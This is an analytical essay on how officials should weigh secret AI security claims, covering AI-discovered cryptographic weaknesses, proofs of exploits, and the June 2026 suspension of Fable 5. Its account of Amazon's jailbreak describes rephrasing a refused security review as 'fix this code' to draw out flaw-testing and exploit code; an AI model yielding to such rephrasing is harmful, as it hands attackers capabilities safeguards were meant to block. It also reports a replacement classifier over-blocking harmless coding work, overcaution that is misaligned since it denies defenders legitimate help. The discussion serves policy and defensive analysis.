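Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks on encryption methods that nobody used in practice. It also raised the question of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a method that people rely on. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported such weaknesses to the US government, and two governments had publicly backed the claim, but only a small group had seen the evidence.

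The weaknesses are in the mathematics of encryption rather than in software mistakes. Secure internet connections depend on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a published key to lock a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock the message or sign. Most systems use either RSA or elliptic curves, and each relies on a problem that takes too long to solve at full size. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

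### The announcements of December 2026

US agencies issued two notices on 2 December that differed sharply in tone. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA press release that told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The release said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". The NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

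The more alarming notice and the calmer one could both be accurate. Spies already store encrypted traffic to read later if they can, so an attack that becomes practical in five years threatens military information that must stay secret for 20, but not a card payment. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) also pointed out that a threat can be immediate but not widespread if only a few organisations can afford the attack. But the agencies wrote that they had made the calmer assessment "in consultation with" the AI companies, so it was not fully independent.

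Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice that day, including Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal".

Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain "the domain of national security". That remark is more informative about the severity than anything in the American notices,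 because it implies that an attack would take the resources of a state.

In a short statement published the same day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that the statement appears to refer to papers Anthropic had published three days earlier, not to the secret findings. The statement is therefore probably not another official confirmation of those findings.

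In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

| Body | What it said | What it had seen, as far as is known |
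|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They separately found weaknesses | Their own findings |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The discoveries affect some cryptography now in use | The companies' disclosures |
| Cloudflare | The matter is urgent | A briefing |
| NCSC | The discovery is new and valid | Information from the US through classified channels |
| NIST | Its post-quantum standards remain secure | Research reported by Anthropic, apparently only the published papers |

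None of these statements shows whether government mathematicians worked through the attack themselves or accepted the companies' account of it. The NCSC has the expertise to check, so its calling the attack "valid" is meaningful evidence, but the evidence would be stronger if Whitehouse had said how the agency reached that verdict.

Other evidence also suggests that the discovery is real. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it could lose intelligence by urging everyone to stop using encryption that it might be able to break. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. On 7 December,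 *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted an Axios report that the administration had asked AI companies to pause this research. Officials would be unlikely to ask for that if they thought the claim was baseless.

Some readers distrusted the warning because of who gave it. Soghoian recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked showed the NSA slipping backdoors into standards, so a push towards new standards could look suspicious. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers mostly from universities, had recommended on 30 November that the same transition continue. It also encouraged people to combine methods based on different mathematics, which protects them if one method turns out to be weak.

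The reassurances deserve less confidence than the claim that a weakness exists. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the 5 December statements as a coordinated attempt to ease fears after a week in which Bitcoin plunged. Officials who wanted to prevent a panic would probably have chosen similar words even if the weakness had been somewhat worse.

### What outsiders could work out

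Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published an interpretation within hours. The NSA had told operators to look for algorithms it doesn't approve for national security systems. Its examples of these algorithms included every elliptic curve except two large ones, but didn't include RSA. Valsorda concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also reasoned that the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would be a serious threat only if someone had also made great progress in building a quantum computer, and none of the notices mentioned such progress.

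The list by itself is weak evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't say any of these algorithms is broken, and that the NSA had approved none of them for national security systems. A list of unapproved algorithms would have included the 256-bit curves regardless of what the companies had found.

The NSA's exceptions suggest that it was less worried about RSA than about 256-bit elliptic curves. It said that old systems might in some cases need 2,048-bit RSA, although it prefers 3,072 bits. It made no such allowance for a 256-bit curve used alone. It did accept one combined with ML-KEM, which Valsorda says went against all its previous recommendations.

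Other clues conflicted. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Soghoian reports that Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it is faster than the method's designers promised, even if the attack would take too much computation to run in practice.

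By 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) had reported that the weakness concerned elliptic curves, as Valsorda had inferred. Keeping the algorithm's name secret had therefore gained less than a week, and hostile governments could read the same clues. The public still couldn't tell how much an attack would cost, which matters most to anyone deciding how fast to act.

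People also drew wrong conclusions. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to Anthropic's published papers on lattices. Whitehouse ruled out that link the next day, and the companies did so again on 5 December. Readers had reason to doubt it from the start, because the NSA was still telling everyone to adopt the lattice standards.

In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair description of the public evidence, but everyone with access to the findings was keeping quiet, so there would have been no public evidence even if the weakness had been severe.

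### How much a second discovery adds

If two teams reach the same result independently, a mistake is much less likely. If each company had a one in ten chance of being wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only one time in 100. If OpenAI had started from Anthropic's argument, an error in that argument could have misled both, and the chance of both being wrong would be closer to one in ten.

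The joint statement doesn't say that the companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither discovery confirms the other, though together they would be better evidence that AI models are good at this kind of mathematics.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic identified the weakness in October and OpenAI "largely reproduced" the result in November. OpenAI may therefore have known there was something to find. If so, its success still helps to show that the mathematics is right, but it is poor evidence that a third laboratory would find the weakness unprompted. Knowing that a weakness exists, and roughly where, makes the search much shorter, as it did for the small models that AISLE showed the flawed FreeBSD function. Whether others could find the weakness unprompted matters because it will stay secret only until someone else does. A dated account of what each team knew would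 show whether OpenAI had such a hint, but the companies have chosen to withhold exact timelines.

The week's other statements count for less than the same number of independent statements would, because the American agencies, the NCSC and Cloudflare were all responding to the same disclosures. A careful reader would count two pieces of evidence: the companies' claim and the judgement of government experts who had access to it.

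Even if the weaknesses were fully confirmed, the AI's part in finding them would still be uncertain. The joint statement says *researchers* found them while testing models. It doesn't say how much of the work the models did, how many attempts they needed or what else they tried without success.

### Attacks that outsiders could check

Anthropic had been far more open about its July results. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a private key.

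| Version | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack cuts the work of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions remain far too hard to break. Anthropic wrote that the model had effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, but the exponents in the table, which are the usual measure of strength, fell by only 28% to 41%. Anyone can correct the claim because Anthropic published the numbers.

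The next day, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a member of CIRG, gave an outside expert's view in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He stressed that nobody had deployed HAWK, and that Anthropic's code broke a deliberately weakened version that HAWK's designers had supplied as a challenge. The code ran in a few hours and demonstrated the weakness well enough. Doubling the keys would restore the lost security in theory, but it would also reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its only selling point. Green was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had combined well-known tools that specialists could have combined themselves.

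HAWK has since left the competition, as zkSecurity noted. Its designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is better evidence that the attack works than any endorsement by Anthropic's partners.

The other July result was much harder to check. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles its input in ten rounds when used with a 128-bit key. Mythos Preview found a way to attack a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster than before. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The model found the method in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

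If the attack behind a secret finding is fast enough to run, an inspector can confirm it in an afternoon by supplying a fresh key and seeing whether the attacker recovers it. If the attack is too slow to run, calling it "valid" can only mean that experts have followed the argument and found no error. Such checks take longer and sometimes fail.

Outsiders could also examine the model's contribution to the AES result, because Anthropic published its researchers' main prompts and the model's reasoning at the crucial step. Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to push it several times to keep looking for something new. The researcher gave encouragement rather than mathematical help, and readers could see this and judge how much it mattered.

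On 30 November Anthropic published a set of results about lattices in a public repository, and CIRG released its review the same day. Anthropic had shown the results to several CIRG members two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum attack in which the number of operations grows much more slowly than expected as one part of the lattice gets bigger. At the sizes ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are hopelessly impractical.

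CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but couldn't say whether they would ever threaten the standards. It also urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

The headline "AI finds attack on post-quantum encryption" would have been accurate for these papers but very misleading. Reviewers could correct that impression at once because they could work out how much computation an attack would take. Nobody outside the group with access to the evidence can do the same for the elliptic-curve weakness.

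### Proving an attack without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind sceptic that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The sceptic hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the sceptic is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

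A vendor could use the same principle to prove that it has an exploit.

1. The vendor and the checker agree on the exact version of a program and on an event that counts as success, such as the program writing outside its own memory.
2. Software converts the sentence "some input makes this program reach that event" into a long list of simple arithmetic conditions. All of them can hold only if such an input exists.
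3. The vendor runs the exploit in private and records the program's state at every step. It then commits itself to that record, in sealed form, so that it can't change anything later.
4. The checker picks random numbers, and the vendor uses them to answer questions that mix together many parts of the record. Extra random values hide the individual parts.
5. The checker tests the answers. If the vendor had faked even one step, the answers would almost certainly be inconsistent.

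The checker learns that the vendor has a working input but nothing else about that input. In many systems a hash function generates the random numbers, so the vendor can publish a single file that anyone can check.

Researchers have done this for real software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded much of the work through its SIEVE programme. An early demonstration in 2021 involved a program for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. In 2023, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues described Cheesecloth, a system that handles much larger programs. They used it to prove that old versions of FFmpeg and OpenSSL contained known flaws. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

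In 2026, Google extended the idea to an attack that nobody can yet run. It had reduced its estimate of how powerful a quantum computer must be to break elliptic-curve cryptography, and it published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the quantum program behind the estimate. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept the result secret to prevent misuse, and that this backfired. Such a proof can show that Google has a program of the stated size that gives correct answers on test inputs, but not how soon anyone will build a machine to run it.

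The most obvious limit is the amount of computing required. The proof has to account for every instruction the program carries out and every use of memory, so it takes vastly more computing than the exploit. Cheesecloth reduces this partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, which may give an attacker a hint. A browser exploit that links four flaws, or an attack that moves through a network, would be much harder to prove than a single bad input to a video decoder.

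The proof also establishes only the exact statement agreed on. If the statement is that a program writes outside its memory, a harmless crash may satisfy it. To support a claim of full control, the statement would have to specify the control gained and the defences that were on. A mistake in the software that performs the checks could let a vendor "prove" something false, so outsiders need to inspect that software as well.

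The most serious limitation of a zero-knowledge proof for judging AI is that it doesn't show where the exploit came from. A vendor could produce the same proof whether a model found the flaw in an hour, its staff spent a year on it, or the vendor bought the exploit from a broker. To support a claim about its model, the vendor would still need traces that an inspector can read.

Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have published such a proof in December without naming the algorithm, which they were trying to keep secret. They could have given one to a government privately, but a government they trusted with the whole attack wouldn't need it. If the attack is practical, an official can test it much more easily by creating a new pair of keys, giving the company the public key, and asking it to return the private one. Success would prove that the attack works while keeping the method secret. The test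 wouldn't help with an attack that is faster than expected but still too slow to finish.

### Other ways to check a secret

A panel of experts with security clearance can judge matters that a mathematical proof can't establish, such as how much the model contributed and how soon others might make the same discovery. CIRG's review shows that outside specialists can reach a useful verdict in two weeks, although CIRG is a volunteer group and its members don't need clearance. A panel reviewing secret evidence would need members who could read the attack in full and an advance agreement that they may publish a short verdict even if it embarrasses the company or the government.

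That agreement matters because secrecy gives experts a reason to stay quiet. Soghoian understands that the people briefed in December had promised to say nothing, and that anyone who spoke out risked losing access to the most important event of their careers. Reviewers who depend on being invited back will hesitate to criticise what they are shown. The panel should therefore include people whose work doesn't depend on the vendor or the agency, and should state what it saw and for how long.

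Confirmation by a second government is quicker. It is most valuable when the second government has its own experts check the attack and doesn't share the first one's reasons for raising or calming fears. Britain shares some of those reasons, because the NCSC and the NSA are close partners and both want organisations to replace old encryption. Whitehouse could have made the confirmation much stronger, without helping an attacker, by saying in one sentence whether British mathematicians had reproduced the result.

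Secure hardware suits cases where a vendor won't hand over its model and a tester won't hand over its questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes sealed areas inside a chip, called trusted execution environments, that run only code both sides have approved. The vendor loads its model and the tester loads its challenges, and neither can see what the other loaded. The chip then issues a signed statement that a model with a certain fingerprint earned a certain score. If the vendor's public service runs on similar hardware, outsiders can also confirm that customers get the same model that was tested.

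Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They also warned that the science of testing AI was still at an early stage. The result of a poor test is uninformative even if it is signed. A vendor could also repeat the test and show only the certificate for its best result, unless the hardware counts the runs.

Delayed publication is the only one of these options that eventually lets everyone check the claim. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in late July. Publishing that soon was easy because nobody was using HAWK. Replacing encryption that is already in use takes years, and the NCSC still gives British organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems.

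Waiting doesn't entirely remove the danger either. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the patch, but new encryption can't protect messages that a spy recorded before the change, so publishing the attack in 2031 could still expose what people sent in 2026. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, which limits how much is left to record. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their methods. They could at least now release a hash commitment to a full account, including the prompts, the failed attempts and what each company knew of the other's work, so that historians and rivals can one day check it.

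## How much evidence each kind of action needs

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an order that led the company to switch off its two newest models for every customer. American officials had never used export controls to restrict an AI model. They acted about a day after hearing of the alleged danger and have not published their evidence. Whether they had enough evidence depends on what they knew, and on how much harm would have come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real danger.

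### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

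Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money by accusing it, so Amazon probably believed what it reported. But Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, while the order applied only to Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Their calls add little evidence unless the companies had run their own tests, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak.

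Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had blocked all users.

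According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Bloomberg later published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but didn't explain what those users could do with the models.

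Officials have since said that the government did check. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI handles such assessments. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's findings, and that the NSA concluded someone could remove the safeguards. Any check before the order took about a day. The NSA also may not have been neutral, because it had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

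The NSA's reported conclusion also settled very little, since nobody disputed that Amazon's prompts worked. Jailbreaks were to be expected. AISI had developed one for Fable 5 within hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS. Officials needed to know what Amazon's jailbreak let an attacker do that the attacker couldn't do otherwise.

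Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, gives the best outside account of the evidence in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the models to review both for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work that any good model should do.

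Anthropic had privately given Moussouris the paper and asked for an opinion, so the accused company chose its own reviewer. Other security experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris says they hadn't read the paper, so their signatures aren't further evidence about what it contained.

Anthropic later tested other models itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed something it hadn't mentioned on 12 June, that Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. (A script that checks a fix may work by triggering the flaw, so this code may be one of the scripts Moussouris described.) All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

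That is good evidence that Amazon's results posed little extra danger. It comes from an interested party, but the government had the report and could repeat the comparison. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Amazon used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. Nobody has published a test of whether "fix this code" would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a model of its strength could find.

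### What ended it

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and proposed changes to its safeguards. CAISI and the NSA told it that the first changes weren't good enough, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure the safeguards as a whole. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

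On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means a controlled product reaching people who shouldn't have it.

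The decision changed after Anthropic altered its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models. No official has said that the original claim was mistaken. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the suspension was weak. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had demanded further fixes.

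### A scale for jailbreaks

After access returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer adds up points on four measures.

| Measure | What raises the score |
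|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of task or target |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can learn the technique more easily |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is, because the scale measures what the attacker gains. If a free scanner or an older model finds the same flaw, blocking the jailbreak takes nothing away from an attacker, who will use the other tool.

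Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could have would score highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be the same, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that danger thresholds for hacking are hard to set because a skill that is advanced today may later be routine for defenders.

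On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. An official should ask how the scorer measured the gain before accepting that rating. A comparison limited to the flaws in the accuser's report can give a score of zero to a technique that would do much more on harder targets. The scorer should also try the jailbreak on unpublished flaws that weaker models have failed to find.

A weaker model also doesn't "do as well" if it identifies the flaw but still flags the code after it has been repaired, as the small models in AISLE's first study often did. The draft partly accounts for this by lowering the gain when a jailbroken model's output is full of false alarms. The scorer should judge the public tools just as strictly, counting their cost and false alarms.

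Anthropic benefits from a scale on which many jailbreaks of its models score zero. It placed one useful limit on its own discretion: the scorer may raise the calculated level but never lower it. A government would still want its own testers to do the scoring. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry before judging its severity. CNAS would also consider whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or throughout a long autonomous task. The CJS draft has no separate measure for that, although it matters a great deal for hacking.

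### When to act

The severity scale shows how much is at stake but not how sure an official should be before acting. Suppose that an action costs *C* whether or not the claim is true, and that if the claim is true, the action averts a loss of *L*. If the probability that the claim is true is *p*, the official who does nothing expects to lose *p* × *L*. Acting is better than doing nothing when that is more than *C*, or

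*p* > *C* / *L*.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. An urgent patch costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, so it is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 2% chance of being true. Suspending a model costs 40 and prevents the same loss, so that chance must be above 80%. The last three columns use the probabilities from the earlier example, in which an official heard a vendor's announcement and then learned that the model had passed an independent test.

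| Action | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | No evidence yet (20%) | Announcement (33%) | Announcement and test (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patching | 1 | 50 | 2% | Patch | Patch | Patch |
| Suspending the model | 40 | 50 | 80% | Don't suspend | Don't suspend | Suspend |

The official should patch before the vendor announces anything, without waiting for the independent test, because even if the model failed, the probability would still be about 10%, well above the 2% needed to justify patching. The decision to suspend should depend on the test: an official who is 33% sure should suspend the model if it passes and leave it alone if it fails. On these figures, running the test first lowers the expected loss from 16.7 to 15.3, so it is worth doing if its total cost, including losses from any delay, is at most 1.3 units.

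The official needs the probability of the claim that makes the action useful. The 89% in the example is the chance that the model can break into a well-defended network. If the vendor's safeguards are on, attackers also need a way past them. If there is a 50% chance that a reported jailbreak lets them use the model's hacking ability, the chance that they can break in with it is about 44%, and the official shouldn't suspend the model.

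The loss averted also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a suspension averts a loss of 45, its threshold is 89%, which the evidence only just reaches. If it averts less than 40, even certainty can't justify it. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak scores zero when public tools do as well. In June, officials could have been certain that Amazon's jailbreak worked and still have had no good reason to withdraw the model.

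An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but a less costly action may be better still. Suppose restricting the model to customers with verified identities costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40. Its threshold is 25%, so the official could do this after the announcement alone. At a probability of 89%, the restriction has an expected net benefit of about 26, compared with 4 for the suspension. CNAS lists several such steps, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Lutnick's partial restoration of Mythos 5 on 26 June shows that the government was able to write a narrower order.

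### Reversal, delay and false alarms

Being able to reverse an action doesn't always lower the evidence it needs, though officials may accept weaker evidence for a suspension because they can lift it later. If a 20-day suspension causes losses of 40 and would prevent losses of 50 if the vendor's claim is true, the claim must be at least 80% likely to justify the suspension. If both losses are spread evenly over the 20 days, lifting the suspension after three days reduces them to 6 and 7.5, so the threshold is still 80%.

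A short suspension is easier to justify if much of the danger comes early. Suppose half the loss would occur in the first three days, before defenders could install a fix. A three-day suspension would still cost 6 but would now prevent a loss of 25, so the threshold would fall to 24%. An official who was 33% sure should then suspend the model and restore it on the fourth day, unless new evidence has raised the probability. The order should state an end date and what would extend it, so that the vendor knows what it has to show.

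Irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, deserve more caution than reversible ones. Evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a model already on sale can therefore be enough to justify delaying an open-weight release by a week.

False alarms are common when the threshold is low. If officials order urgent patches for claims with a 2% chance of being true, 49 of every 50 patches will be unnecessary. That is acceptable as long as each patch costs only 1. But a team that can handle five urgent patches a week and is told to install 50 has to neglect other work, which raises the cost of each patch. A factory that must stop production to install a patch might face a cost of 10, which would raise its threshold to 20%. The same warning can therefore justify patching office computers tonight but only shielding the factory's systems until its next planned shutdown.

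People also stop responding to warnings that keep turning out to be wrong. The June shutdown also risked discouraging reports. A company that sees one call lead to the shutdown of a partner's product has a reason to keep its next finding private or give it only to the vendor. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

A false alarm can do lasting harm even after the government reverses its decision. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocks more legitimate work. Moussouris argued that such "trigger-happy guardrails" hold back defenders while the flaws remain in the software. Moussouris's firm helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, but Anthropic itself reported the extra blocking.

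### The least evidence for each action

The table shows the least that would justify each action in an ordinary case. A larger possible loss would justify acting on less.

| Action | Cost if the claim is false | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to defenders | Wasted attention, and less trust in the next warning | A specific claim from someone who has seen the evidence, and advice that would be sensible anyway |
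| Emergency patching | Downtime and broken systems | The maintainer's confirmation of the flaw, or a successful reproduction by someone else |
| Procurement | Money, and staff time spent on false reports | A trial on the buyer's own systems against the current tool, with equal budgets |
| Access limits | Lost defensive work and lost sales | An independent tester's reproduction of the danger, and a comparison with public tools |
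| Military or intelligence reliance | A failed or exposed operation | Repeated success on unseen, actively defended networks, with complete traces and all failures reported |

Officials can give advice on thin evidence if they recommend something worth doing anyway. The agencies that urged a faster switch to new encryption in December 2026 had already recommended the switch. Advice to buy a particular vendor's product needs much more evidence, because following it costs money and the vendor profits.

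Emergency patching hardly depends on what AI can do. If the maintainer has confirmed a serious flaw, it doesn't matter whether a model, a fuzzer or a person found it. General claims about AI matter more for longer-term plans, such as how many people to assign to patching. A security team can start hiring before it knows whether a vendor has exaggerated, because a small error in staffing is easy to correct.

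Unlike a regulator, a buyer can try the product on its own systems. The trial should meet the same conditions as a fair replication and include planted flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. A short contract with payment for confirmed flaws limits how much money the buyer loses if the product doesn't work as claimed. A public test score can help a buyer decide which products to try, but it isn't enough evidence to justify a purchase.

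Before limiting access to a model, officials need to establish that it has a dangerous ability, that attackers can use that ability, and that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere. If any of these is false, limiting access loses most of its benefit. The accuser and the vendor can both supply evidence, but neither should run the deciding test.

Relying on a model in a military or intelligence operation requires a different calculation, because most of the harm occurs only if the claim is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful operation gains 10 and a failed one loses 90. If *p* is the chance of success on a particular target, relying on the model is worthwhile only if *p* × 10 is more than (1 − *p*) × 90, which means *p* must be above 90%. Even the 89% in the earlier example would fall short. A single success in a laboratory therefore isn't enough, although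 it would be enough to justify warning defenders. The agency also needs to know how often defenders notice the model, which AISI's ranges couldn't measure.

An intelligence agency can't test an adversary's claim about its AI's hacking ability. It can still tell its own side to prepare for the worst, because preparing takes few resources. Attacking the adversary on the same evidence would be reckless.

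### Existing schemes

Several organisations already grade evidence or give officials power to collect it, but none requires stronger evidence for more burdensome actions.

AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They run from a time-limited audit at level 1 to continuous checks designed to withstand deception at level 4. The levels describe how far a reader can trust an audit, not how dangerous the model is, so a thorough audit could still conclude that a claim is probably false. The levels would be most useful for the two most demanding actions in the table. The other actions have less need for them because a buyer can run its own trial and a maintainer can check its own code.

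American intelligence analysts follow *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, which requires them to state how likely an event is separately from how confident they are in that judgement. On its scale, 33% is "unlikely" and 89% is "very likely". An official who ignored every "unlikely" threat would fail to order patches well worth their cost. Confidence depends on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. It helps an official decide whether to look for more evidence, because new information can easily change a low-confidence estimate. If that estimate is close to the threshold for acting, it may be better to run a quick test before deciding.

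The June executive order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for the classified testing process due by 1 August (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The White House said it had met the deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the document in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then federal agencies were being sued over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

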